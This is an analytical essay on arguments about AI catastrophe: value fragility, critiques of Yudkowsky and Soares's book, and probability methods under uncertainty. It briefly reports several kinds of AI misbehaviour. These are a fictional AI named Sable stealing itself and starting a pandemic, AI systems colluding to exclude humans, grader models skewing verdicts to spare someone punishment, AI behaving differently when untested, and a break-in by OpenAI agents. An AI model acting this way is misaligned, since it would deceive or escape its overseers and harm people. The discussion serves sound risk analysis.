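Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that even if developers do much better than a random draw and give an AI most of what humans care about, the result could still be worthless. He imagines a mind with almost all human values except the dislike of repetition, which finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time. A second mind knows which feelings humans enjoy but not that the feelings should be about something real, so it feels as if it has helped a friend without ever helping one. A third values everything humans do except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky allows that not every such omission would destroy all value.

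He says he'd be happy with an unfamiliar future, even a galaxy of strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and pursue pleasures he couldn't understand. But he argues that a wonderful future happens only if something wants it and works for it. An AI that wants paperclips has no reason to notice that they are pointless to want.

Fragility in this sense concerns whether the future is any good, which is a somewhat different question from whether humans survive. The people in the second example could be alive and well, each in a machine that feeds them pleasant illusions. That would probably be a catastrophe as defined in this report, since they would have permanently lost control, but it wouldn't be extinction. To conclude from the fragility of value that humans would die, Yudkowsky also needs humans to be among the things that a slightly wrong goal leaves out.

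The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, finds the argument incomplete. He credits Katja Grace with noticing that its examples delete rather specific things: boredom, contact with reality and consciousness. These examples don't show that any small change would be fatal. Yudkowsky comes closer to claiming that elsewhere, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, where he says that mutating an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness would rapidly reduce the value of what an AI made from it. The nearest thing to a formal argument that Carlsmith knows of is that a slightly wrong goal may agree with the right one on ordinary options but diverge from it when a powerful search reaches extraordinary ones.

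Carlsmith's main objection is that the same reasoning applies to most humans. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetition of the best experience, or with a blissful life inside an experience machine. By Yudkowsky's standard, a future they designed would be worth nothing to Carlsmith. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, would fill the universe with bliss if they had unlimited power. Negative utilitarians, who only want to prevent suffering, might prefer it empty, even though the two groups have similar brains and often read the same blogs. Even two classical utilitarians could disagree this much if they defined pleasure slightly differently.

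Defenders can reply that humans are far more like each other than any AI is like a human. Yudkowsky told Patel something similar about breeding people to be kinder and more intelligent, which would at least begin with minds "already very, very similar to yours". Carlsmith accepts the similarity, but says nobody has shown that it is enough. One could hope that humans would agree after enough thought, but he regards that as a convenient assumption that still needs a defence.

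Yudkowsky gives another reason, also quoted by Carlsmith, to expect AI systems to become very capable while their goals go astray. If an AI is wrong about how steel bends, the bridges it designs will fall down, and the failures will show that something needs fixing. "Reality doesn't 'hit back'" in the same way against a goal that produces the right behaviour in every test and different behaviour outside the tests. This seems correct, but Carlsmith points out that reality doesn't correct human values in this way either, and he thinks that a great many humans with that much power would do far better than paperclips. If he's right, values can differ quite a lot before everything is lost. The fragility argument then needs an account of how large a difference is fatal, which the three examples don't supply.

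### Endpoints and paths

Patel complained that Yudkowsky's theory makes only one prediction, the astonishing one that everyone will die, and doesn't predict what the world will look like in the years before. Yudkowsky answered that the end of a process is sometimes easier to predict than the route. Someone who plays against AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, can predict that it will reach a winning position without knowing how it will get there. Any beginner can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat them, but they would have to be as good at chess as Stockfish to predict its every move.

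The example does show that someone can be confident about an outcome without knowing the details, and it is a good answer to people who reject the forecast merely because nobody can describe the steps. However, the beginner knows both that Stockfish is much stronger than she is and that its goal is to checkmate her. A future AI might also be much stronger than she is, but the dispute is about whether its goals would be opposed to hers. If she knew only that an AI was very strong, she could predict that it would achieve its goals, which fits step 2 of the argument. The chess example doesn't show that those goals would leave no room for her. Yudkowsky himself told Patel that predicting the future is "not quite like that".

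Stockfish also comes up in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They say that a program that defends its pieces and sets traps "wants" to win in the only sense that matters, and that training any mind to succeed also trains it to want things. *Book Review*, in the newsletter Changing Lanes, objects that they never establish this for capable AI in general. Its author has since added that a report from Anthropic may show it starting to happen. Models that graded transcripts gave a positive verdict about 74% of the time when they read that a negative one would get the transcript's author punished, and 3% of the time when they read that a positive one would do so. If the models did want something, it was apparently to spare someone from punishment, which is a familiar human goal.

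Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that the more intelligent side is guaranteed to win outside chess. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story about an AI named Sable, which steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth in power plants. Kraus notes that people could strengthen each obstacle Sable gets past before it gets there. Companies could guard their models better, biology labs could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could read everything a stronger one writes. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents by then, some of which would resist a takeover. Both would be like adding pieces to the weaker side in the middle of a chess game, which the rules don't allow.

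Yudkowsky and Soares reply in the book's online supplement that humans wouldn't know how to steer any of those other systems either, so the systems might cooperate with one another and leave humans out. Kraus answers that steering them may be easier than they think and might not have to work perfectly to prevent widespread collusion. The confident forecast about the endpoint seems to rest on a prior belief that AI goals are very hard to control. The extra agents help humans only if that belief is wrong, in which case they could make a large difference.

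### Errors in a model of rockets

Patel asked whether Yudkowsky's near-zero chance of survival took into account that his own model might be wrong. Yudkowsky replied that the model no doubt contains many errors, but that the hard part would be finding one that makes everything work better. An engineer with a lousy model of rockets, he said, doesn't usually find that her rocket needs half the fuel, flies twice as far and lands twice as precisely as she calculated.

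This is a good argument against someone whose plan for safe AI depends on a shaky theory. Few ways of putting together metal and fuel make a working rocket, so mistakes nearly always hurt. But Yudkowsky's model predicts failure. When a bad engineer calculates that a rocket will explode, the crew is better off if she is wrong. The analogy supports him only if survival is as delicate as a rocket launch, and he needs the ignorance prior or the fragility argument to show that.

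For example, suppose someone's model gives a 99% chance of catastrophe, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that the model is worthless. If her estimate without the model would be 10%, her overall estimate should be about 81%. Yudkowsky would object to the 10%. He thinks that someone with no model should still expect to die, because so few goals leave humans alive. If he is right, doubting the model barely changes the estimate. Patel argued that someone at 99% has much more room to move down than up. Yudkowsky accepted this but said that in the last 20 years he had rarely learned that the problem was easier than he thought.

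The book also likens controlling a superintelligence to running a nuclear reactor, defending a computer network and sending out a space probe, whose defects often show up only after launch. Kraus thinks such comparisons are informative but can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. The authors concede in their supplement that some analogies make the problem look easier, then list ways in which it is harder than the problem of nuclear weapons, since bombs don't copy or improve themselves. Kraus regards this as just one more analogy and answers with another, that nuclear weapons descend from lethal explosives and AI mostly from harmless chat assistants. He wrote that in December 2025, before the break-in by 700 of OpenAI's agents, and it is less persuasive now.

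People who accept the novelty claim should be especially wary of arguing from failed rockets and reactors. If AI is so unlike past technologies that their safety record is a poor guide to it, then these failures are a poor guide too. Yudkowsky can still use them to explain what he means by a hard problem, but they would be weak evidence that AI is one.

### The "easy call" and its reviewers

Yudkowsky and Soares don't try to predict when superintelligence, meaning AI better than any human at almost every mental task, will arrive, because they consider that hard. But they think it is an "easy call" what would happen to everyone if somebody built it soon using anything like current methods. They argue in their fifth chapter that a future full of flourishing people is not the most efficient way to fulfil "strange alien purposes", so it wouldn't happen, any more than humans would happen to build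 all their houses with a prime number of stones.

Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as obvious a priori and seem to resent having to defend it. She acknowledges that they answer five objections, namely that an AI might find humans useful, trade with them, want a different variety of human, keep them as pets, or not care enough to kill them. She finds some of the answers good and others less convincing. Transformer's *Book Review* similarly argues that they can't explain why humans keep monkeys around when eliminating them might serve human aims better. Their answer about pets is that an AI could design something it would like more. But humans could probably breed monkeys they found more entertaining, and they haven't replaced the existing ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that humans have not had the power to use every forest for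 something else, and that monkeys have done badly wherever people wanted the land.

On the EA Forum, *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* questions whether an AI's purposes would be alien at all, arguing that it is more natural to assume an AI trained to do something will prefer doing that thing, not something vastly different and more harmful. The book's reply is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction but produced creatures that crave ice cream. Kraus doesn't think this settles the question, because no engineer was watching over evolution who could pause it, try out clever tests and change course.

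Collier's most important objection is about how quickly AI's abilities will grow. The book says that humanity gets only one real attempt at controlling a superintelligence, because a failed attempt kills everyone. That is much easier to believe if AI leaps from below human ability to far above it. If ability rises gradually, people can learn from each generation of systems before they build the next. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a sudden leap. Collier still thinks that certainty of doom depends on one.

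The supplement's fuller reply, as Kraus reports it, is that any AI people can test safely is one that couldn't kill everyone, and the first AI that could is in a different situation, however gradually it arrived. Relying on the earlier tests would be like trusting a spacecraft near Mars because it worked on Earth. This is a real difficulty, even without a sudden leap. Kraus answers that the supplement never makes clear why the break between the two situations would be so clean. A spacecraft tested only on Earth might well fail near Mars, but it might also work, partly because of those tests.

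The philosopher William MacAskill asked much the same in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Defenders of the book say that critics misread it, and that it calls present safety research insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that it is insufficient, even with help from AI systems close to human level. He gives 1–40% as an example of a high but not extreme risk of AI takeover, and puts his own estimate at 1–10%. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris made a similar complaint, that the book rests its whole case on a claim it fails to justify, when much weaker claims would support many of the same policies. Still, in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* he calls its first two parts the best available explanation of the risk for a general audience.

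Collier also notices that the conclusion has stayed the same while the facts changed. In the book, AI will have strange goals partly because developers train it and can't write its values in by hand. In 2006, Yudkowsky expected people to write AI systems by hand, but he still concluded that their goals would become alien as the AI improved itself. She takes this as a sign that the authors use evidence only when it suits them. A more charitable explanation is that the argument was always mainly about ignorance, and ignorance about an AI's goals doesn't depend on how it is built. But an ignorance prior is only a starting point, and there is much more to know about AI systems now than in 2006.

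## The case that ignorance supports no single probability

Alexander's rule turns total ignorance into a probability of 50%, and Yudkowsky's lottery reasoning turns it into near-certainty. Defenders of imprecise probability think both make the same mistake of deriving a number without knowing what process will produce the outcome. Nobody knows in any detail how a future AI will come to have its goals, or how people will respond to it.

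### Risk, uncertainty and a bag of toothpaste

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished "risk", where someone can work out the odds, as an insurer can from thousands of house fires, from "uncertainty", where a case is too unlike any others for that. John Maynard Keynes made a similar point in 1937 about matters such as the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. On such matters, he wrote, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" (quoted in Elga 2010, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*).

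The philosopher Adam Elga rejects imprecise probability, but he gives one of the best examples in its favor. A stranger pulls three objects from a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is it that the next object will be toothpaste? We have no statistics on such bags, no theory of the people who carry them, and no obvious symmetry between the possibilities. Any exact answer, such as 54%, seems arbitrary, and more computing power wouldn't change that.

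Having little evidence isn't enough to cause this problem. Elga points out that hardly anyone has evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but everyone should be very close to 50% confident that it was. The bag is different because it is unclear what the evidence supports. AI catastrophe seems more like the bag, because people have plenty of evidence about AI and disagree about what it shows.

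The philosopher James Joyce thinks a rational person in this position should have a range of probabilities. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, sets out Joyce's 2010 version of the view. The committee that represents a person's beliefs should have a member for every opinion compatible with her evidence. If she chose just one opinion, she would be acting as if she had evidence she doesn't have. She counts as thinking one thing more likely than another only if every member of the committee agrees that it is.

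### How novelty could widen a range

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst has a committee like this for AI. All the members put the chance of catastrophe at 1% if past technologies are a good guide. If they are a poor guide, the members' estimates range from 1% to 60%. At first, every member is 93% sure that past technologies are a good guide. The most worried member therefore gives about 5% (0.93 × 1% + 0.07 × 60%) and the least worried gives 1%, so the analyst's range is 1–5%. She then accepts the novelty claim in full, and her range becomes 1–60%.

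Before, she could say that catastrophe was less likely than rolling a six with a fair die, because every probability in her range was well below 17%. Now she can't say whether it is more or less likely, though she can still reject 90%. The midpoint of her range has risen from 3% to about 30%, but Joyce wouldn't call either figure her estimate.

Novelty isn't quite neutral even here, since no member's figure fell and all but the least worried member's rose. The figures rose because the first range was close to zero, which left far more room above it than below. If an analyst had started at 90–95%, perhaps because she trusted comparisons with failed rockets, her range might have widened downwards when she gave those comparisons up.

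### Narayanan and Kapoor on estimates of AI risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a related argument to government. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they don't object to researchers forecasting existential risk from AI or to companies using those forecasts. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for instance by limiting open releases of AI models, has to justify this to the public, and that a guess isn't enough justification, even if an expert made it. They consider three ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

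The forecaster could estimate the odds from past cases. Car insurers do this well, and using a different set of accident data might change their estimates by only 20% or so. People have tried to do the same for AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They call extinction from AI "an event like no other", which is close to the novelty claim. They conclude from this that nobody can estimate the odds.

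A good theory could make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists can use data on thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large ones hit the Earth. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would ruin global agriculture. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a set of guesses about how much computation it would take to match a human brain. These guesses are much less reliable than the asteroid models and don't address loss of control.

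That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor take their evidence from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in late 2022 and which they consider the best exercise of its kind. Participants spent months trying to change each other's minds about risks such as extinction from AI by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
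|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Forecasting experts | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of the forecasters changed their minds, although they were offered money for persuading others. Disagreement this wide doesn't show that every estimate is baseless, since one group may have reasoned better. The written explanations cast more doubt on the estimates because, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, the forecasters mostly speculated as anyone else would, for example that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident.

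They also argue that track records can't show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. On an ordinary mix of events, the better forecaster would need to make about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, or a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of scoring higher. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare dangers.

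That is too strong. A forecaster who gives a 1% probability to each of a thousand unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million should expect about ten to happen, and almost certainly none will. But it is hard to find a thousand rare events similar enough to an AI catastrophe for this test to be informative. So their argument about track records depends mostly on their earlier point about the lack of comparable cases.

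Narayanan and Kapoor stop short of defending imprecise probability. They largely agree with Alexander that a unique event can in principle be given a probability, and say only that nobody has a well-supported one for this event. They also aren't neutral about the size of the risk. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. They reply that this is about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic, which implies a threshold of roughly 0.015%. They list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, but leave out reasons for underestimating it because they think the burden of proof is on people who want restrictions.

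They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One reader asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. They could answer that people can sometimes know that a policy increases a risk without knowing how large the risk is. The members of a committee, for example, could all agree that a policy raises the risk while disagreeing about how high it was before. But the claim that restrictions would increase risk is also about the long-term effects of an unprecedented technology, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay.

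### What bets reveal

Critics of imprecise probability say that a person's bets reveal her probability even if she refuses to state one. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong in June 2026, a commenter imagined offering a bet to someone in a separate reality who will find out what AI does to us but won't be affected by it. The bet pays her a billion dollars if AI doesn't kill everyone, and she loses one cent if it does. It would be absurd to turn this down, and the commenter said that anyone who accepts has an implied probability. The post's author partly agreed, but said he would be unwilling to bet at close to even odds and more willing the further the odds were from even.

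This answer seems reasonable, because accepting the bet shows only that someone's probability of extinction is below about 99.999999999%. Further bets would set tighter limits, but these would narrow to a single number only if the person would take one side or the other at every price. The analyst with a range of 1–60% wouldn't. Suppose she is in the separate reality, where she could collect on a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe. She would buy the ticket for less than $1 and sell it for more than $60, and at any price in between she might do neither. Someone with a probability of exactly 30% would buy at $29 and sell at $31.

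Some people's bets don't fit any single probability. With the urn that holds thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow, many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". The first choice implies that red is more likely than blue, and the second implies the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some experiments found this pattern to be rarer than people usually assume. People may also choose this way because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage over them.

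Elga has a stronger argument, which uses two bets on whether it will rain:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Someone offers a person the two bets one after the other, and she knows in advance that both are coming. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. If she had a single probability for rain, she would take at least one, because A is worth taking if that probability is below 60% and B is worth taking if it is above 40%. But if her range for rain is 10–80%, she has no clear reason to take A, and then no clear reason to take B. If her range allows her to refuse each bet, she can end up with nothing when she could have had $5 for certain.

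Elga considers several ways that someone with a range of probabilities could avoid refusing both bets. She could bet according to the midpoint of her range, but then she would have to value a ticket that pays $100 if it rains at exactly $45, which is as arbitrary as a probability of exactly 45%. Her range could narrow each time she acts, but then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain. She could plan to take bet B if she refuses bet A. Elga objects that when she is offered B, her choice has the same consequences as it would if nobody had offered her A, so if she cares only about money, it is hard to see why she should treat the two situations differently.

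Elga concluded that no acceptable rule for choosing with a range would avoid the problem. But Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended the rule of picking the option whose worst expected result, across all the probabilities in the range, is best. Suppose someone who follows this rule has a range of 0–100% for rain. She can see in advance that if she takes A, she will then take B, because that turns a possible loss of $10 into a certain gain of $5, and that if she refuses A, she will refuse B as well and get nothing. So she takes both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that this rule escapes his argument.

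The rule also has disadvantages. Elga mentions that following it sometimes means paying to avoid learning relevant information. The analyst would also have to judge a project that only a catastrophe could ruin as if the chance of catastrophe were 60%, using only the estimate of the most pessimistic member of her committee.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply instead that Elga assumes too much about what rationality requires. They defend rules that let a person refuse both bets, a choice Elga finds absurd. Even if refusing both is absurd, it doesn't follow that she must have a precise opinion about rain, because she can see that the two bets together guarantee $5 without any opinion about the weather.

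### Ranges that evidence can't narrow

A person who knows nothing might give a range of 0–100%, but then she can't learn from evidence. Suppose a test produces an alarming result that is ten times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. That result should raise a starting probability of 50% to 91%, 1% to about 9%, and 0.1% to about 1%. Every figure in the range can be reached from some lower starting probability, so the range is still 0–100%. No number of further tests would narrow it unless one of them completely ruled out either catastrophe or its absence.

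Narrower ranges do respond to evidence. After the same alarming result, the analyst's range of 1–60% becomes about 9–94%. An equally strong reassuring result would make it about 0.1–13%. The alarming result widens her range but is still informative, because she can no longer take 1% seriously.

Joyce accepts that some beliefs will get stuck in this way. The statistician Peter Walley, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wasn't troubled by it either, because he thought that complete ignorance was a rather trivial state and that people could learn if they started from ranges only close to it. The philosopher Susanna Rinard goes further and argues that 0–100% is never a legitimate state of belief.

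Vallinder thinks the problem is much more widespread than Joyce realizes. If the evidence alone decides who is on the committee, someone with almost no evidence has to include almost every possible view, and nearly all her beliefs will be stuck from the beginning. To avoid this, she has to leave out some views that her evidence doesn't rule out. Her choice of range is then partly personal, so she can hardly criticize someone else for choosing a single number on partly personal grounds.

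The analyst's range of 1–60% has this problem. Her committee has no member at 0.01% or 99%, although some informed people hold views close to each. If she includes them, her range will be so wide that she learns very little from it. If she leaves them out, she needs a reason, presumably one about how AI systems get their goals or how much damage a slightly wrong goal would do. Someone who prefers a single probability could use the same reason.

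## What wider uncertainty does to the probability of catastrophe

Unlike the analyst with her range of 1–60%, someone who gives each outcome a single probability usually can't become more uncertain about AI without changing her estimate of the probability of catastrophe. As she spreads her probability over a wider range of outcomes, some of it moves between catastrophic outcomes and the rest. Her estimate usually rises if she started with most of her probability on non-catastrophic outcomes, and falls otherwise.

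### A line across a bell curve

Suppose we could score every outcome of advanced AI on one scale, where 0 is a world about as good as today's and anything below −3 is a catastrophe. Suppose also that a person's beliefs about the score form a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation measures how spread out the distribution is, and about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the average.

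| Average outcome | Standard deviation | Catastrophe (below −3) | Extremely good (above +3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.13% | 0.13% |
| 0 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 0 | 3 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| −5 | 1 | 97.7% | almost 0% |
| −5 | 2 | 84.1% | 0.003% |
| −5 | 4 | 69.1% | 2.3% |

If someone with an average of 0 doubles her standard deviation from 1 to 2, her probability of catastrophe rises about fiftyfold, though she has learned nothing bad about AI. For her, "we should be more uncertain" and "catastrophe is more likely than I thought" are the same claim. Her probability of an extremely good outcome rises by the same amount, as the symmetry argument implies. For someone whose average is −5, greater uncertainty lowers the probability of catastrophe.

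As these curves widen, both estimates approach 50% but never cross it, because in the limit half of each curve lies on each side of the line. So widening alone can't make an optimist as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, or make Yudkowsky an optimist.

The AI researchers in the surveys leaned towards good outcomes, so an average slightly above 0 may describe their views better. With an average of 1, raising the standard deviation from 1 to 2 raises the probability of catastrophe from 0.003% to 2.3%, and that of extremely good outcomes from 2.3% to 15.9%. The same change can support optimism, because extremely good outcomes gain far more probability, or worry, because a negligible risk of catastrophe becomes about 700 times higher.

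All of this assumes that the average stays the same while the curve widens. Novelty might lower the average too, because it makes the record of past inventions a weaker reason to expect a fairly good outcome. If the average drops from 0 to −1 as the standard deviation goes from 1 to 2, the probability of catastrophe rises to 15.9% instead of 6.7%. The table also takes the first curve as given, and people disagree about what it should be based on.

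Depending on the shape of the curve, wider uncertainty can also lower the probability of catastrophe. Suppose someone puts 10% of her probability at −4, because she thinks AI might quietly and permanently push people out of power. She then becomes less sure how that would end, so she moves half of the 10% to −6, where AI kills everyone, and half to −2, where people lose a lot of power but eventually win it back. Her average hasn't changed and her beliefs are more spread out, but her probability of catastrophe has fallen from 10% to 5%.

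If the 10% had started at −2 and she had split it between −4 and 0, her probability of catastrophe would have risen by five points. Someone with a low estimate of catastrophe has far more probability above the line than below it, so widening her uncertainty usually raises that estimate. Whether it does in her case depends on which outcomes she has become less certain about.

### Averaging over different levels of risk

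People can also be unsure how dangerous AI is. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views, one on which the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% and one on which it is 40%. Her overall probability should be the ordinary average, about 20%. To see why, imagine a thousand planets, half with each level of risk. We would expect about 200 catastrophes on the 500 dangerous planets and at most one or two on the others. She doesn't know which kind of planet she lives on, so her chance of catastrophe is about 200 in 1,000.

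Some people would instead summarize her view with the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. This gives 2%, which is twenty times as large as 0.1% and a twentieth of 40%. It is the midpoint of the two estimates when we compare them by ratio, and it can be a sensible way to describe a group of forecasts. But it isn't the probability of a catastrophe, and anyone who sold insurance at 2% across the thousand planets would go bankrupt.

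The difference matters because people often think about small risks in ratios. A forecaster who says "about 1%, give or take a factor of ten" might be equally confident in 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The median and the geometric mean are both 1%, but the average is 3.7%. If she widened the factor to thirty, the average would be about 10%, though her best guess would still be 1%.

If someone thinks humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 10%, the average is 3.7%, so her probability of catastrophe is 96.3% rather than the 99% implied by her middle estimate. Uncertainty that extends equally far in percentage points on both sides of an estimate doesn't change the average, so someone evenly torn between 1% and 19% should still say 10%.

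### When the argument itself may be wrong

One reason to doubt a probability is that the argument behind it may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, it really gives the chance of the disaster if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", they give the full probability as:

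P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The total risk is the chance that the argument is sound times the risk if it is, plus the chance that the argument is flawed times the risk in that case. Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion and looks very solid, with only a one in a thousand chance of a flaw. If the risk given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the possibility of a flaw adds one in a million. The total is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

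The chance that the report is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if they all faced as much scrutiny as top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though mistakes can kill. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

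Particle physics has a more extreme example. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰, though physicists have published no such figure. We can't treat 10⁻⁴⁰ as the chance of disaster, because people make mistakes far more often than that. But the figure does show that any serious risk from the collider would have to come from an error in the physics or its application.

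Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument could just as well lower the probability as raise it. But they argue that when an argument gives an extremely low figure, doubt raises the estimate, because almost any other figure is higher. The reverse holds for an extremely high figure. For moderate figures, a small chance of error makes little difference, perhaps moving 10% to 10.001%.

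Arguments about AI are much less reliable than arguments about particle collisions, so the effect is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one argument implies a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, another implies 95%, and someone with neither argument would say 10%.

| Chance that the argument is sound | Probability after the argument for safety | Probability after the argument for doom |
|---|---|---|
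| 100% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 86.5% |
| 60% | 4.1% | 61% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% |

A 10% chance of error multiplies the low estimate by about eleven but takes less than a tenth off the high one. In percentage points, though, the high estimate falls by more than the low one rises, because 95% is much further than 0.1% from the 10% that the person would give with no argument. Both estimates move closer to that 10% as the chance of error grows.

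The camps disagree about that fallback figure. If someone's fallback is 90%, as Yudkowsky's might be, an argument for safety with a 60% chance of being sound leaves her estimate of the risk at about 36%. With a fallback of 1%, her estimate would be below 0.5%. The formula accounts for the risk that remains if the argument is wrong, but people have to estimate the size of that risk separately.

The fallback probability can also depend on why an argument fails. Suppose a company argues that its AI is safe because it behaved well in every test. That argument may be wrong because the AI behaves differently when nobody is testing it, which would be more alarming than having run no tests. An argument for doom might fail because training turns out to shape an AI's goals reliably, which would be unusually good news. So it can be a mistake to use the same 10% fallback for both arguments.

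Ord and colleagues suggest splitting the chance that an argument is sound into the chances that its theory is adequate, that its model applies the theory adequately, and that its calculations are correct. For an argument about AI, these might be 90%, 80% and 99% (again, invented numbers), which multiply to about a 71% chance that the argument is sound. Most of the doubt comes from the theory and the model, so checking the arithmetic again would hardly help. A second argument can reduce the doubt, but only if it doesn't share the first one's weak points. If two safety arguments both assume people can tell when an AI is deceiving them, both fail if that assumption is wrong.

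Wider uncertainty can stop someone from treating a risk as zero, but it doesn't show how high the risk is. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance that artificial superintelligence arrives within five years. Someone who put the chance of arrival at 1%, and the chance that arrival would lead to catastrophe also at 1%, would get a combined risk of 0.01%. Whether that is worth acting on depends on the stakes.

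### Can uncertainty make the risk smaller?

*Dissolving AI Risk* (2022) claims that people overestimate the risk from AI because they ignore how uncertain they are. Its author, a health economist, posted it on the EA Forum as Froolow, and one version gives the name Alex Bates. It was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if people build AGI. The fund said a figure below 3% would be a major change.

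The essay uses a model that Joe Carlsmith published in 2021, in which catastrophe requires six steps to happen in turn. Froolow asked readers of three forums where people often discuss AI risk to estimate each step, and 42 replied, of whom 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. Catastrophe here means that an AI outside human control permanently disempowers humanity, so it excludes people deliberately using AI to destroy humanity. Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Bates gives these averages:

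| Step, if people build AGI | All 42 | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| AI that does what people intend is much harder to build than AI that only looks attractive to use | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| It meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
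| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| All six steps multiplied together | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

After reaching 18.7%, Froolow applied a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in 2018 to study why nobody has seen any aliens. A computer picked one answer for each of the six steps, possibly from different respondents, and multiplied the six answers together. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, while around 5% were at 50% or more. Their geometric mean was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure.

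Froolow explains the drop by saying that high and low answers don't cancel out when we multiply them. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give about 1.3%. Even if the sixth answer is 100%, the result is still 1.3%, because multiplying by a probability can't raise it. This correctly explains why so many of the 5,000 results were small.

*Dissolving AI Risk* doesn't show that the average risk is small. A reader pointed out in a comment that when the computer picks each answer independently, the average result should equal the product of the average answers for each step. Froolow checked and got 9.74% this way, against 9.65% from the simulation, so mixing the answers left the average almost unchanged. The fall from there to 1.6% came from summarizing the same results with a geometric mean. The rest of the gap, from 18.7% to 9.7%, arose because the table uses a different kind of average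 for the steps.

A second reader noticed that the essay's figures don't fit a total of 1.6%. The essay gave a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. That possibility alone adds at least 2.66% (0.076 × 35%) to the total, even if every other world is safe.

Another commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk*, who worked at the FTX Foundation, imagined flipping a fair coin to decide whether the next coin lands heads 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The chance of heads is 50%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9% for heads and 9.9% for tails, which leaves about 80% unaccounted for. Froolow replied that the essay takes the geometric mean of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). That method gives 50% in this example.

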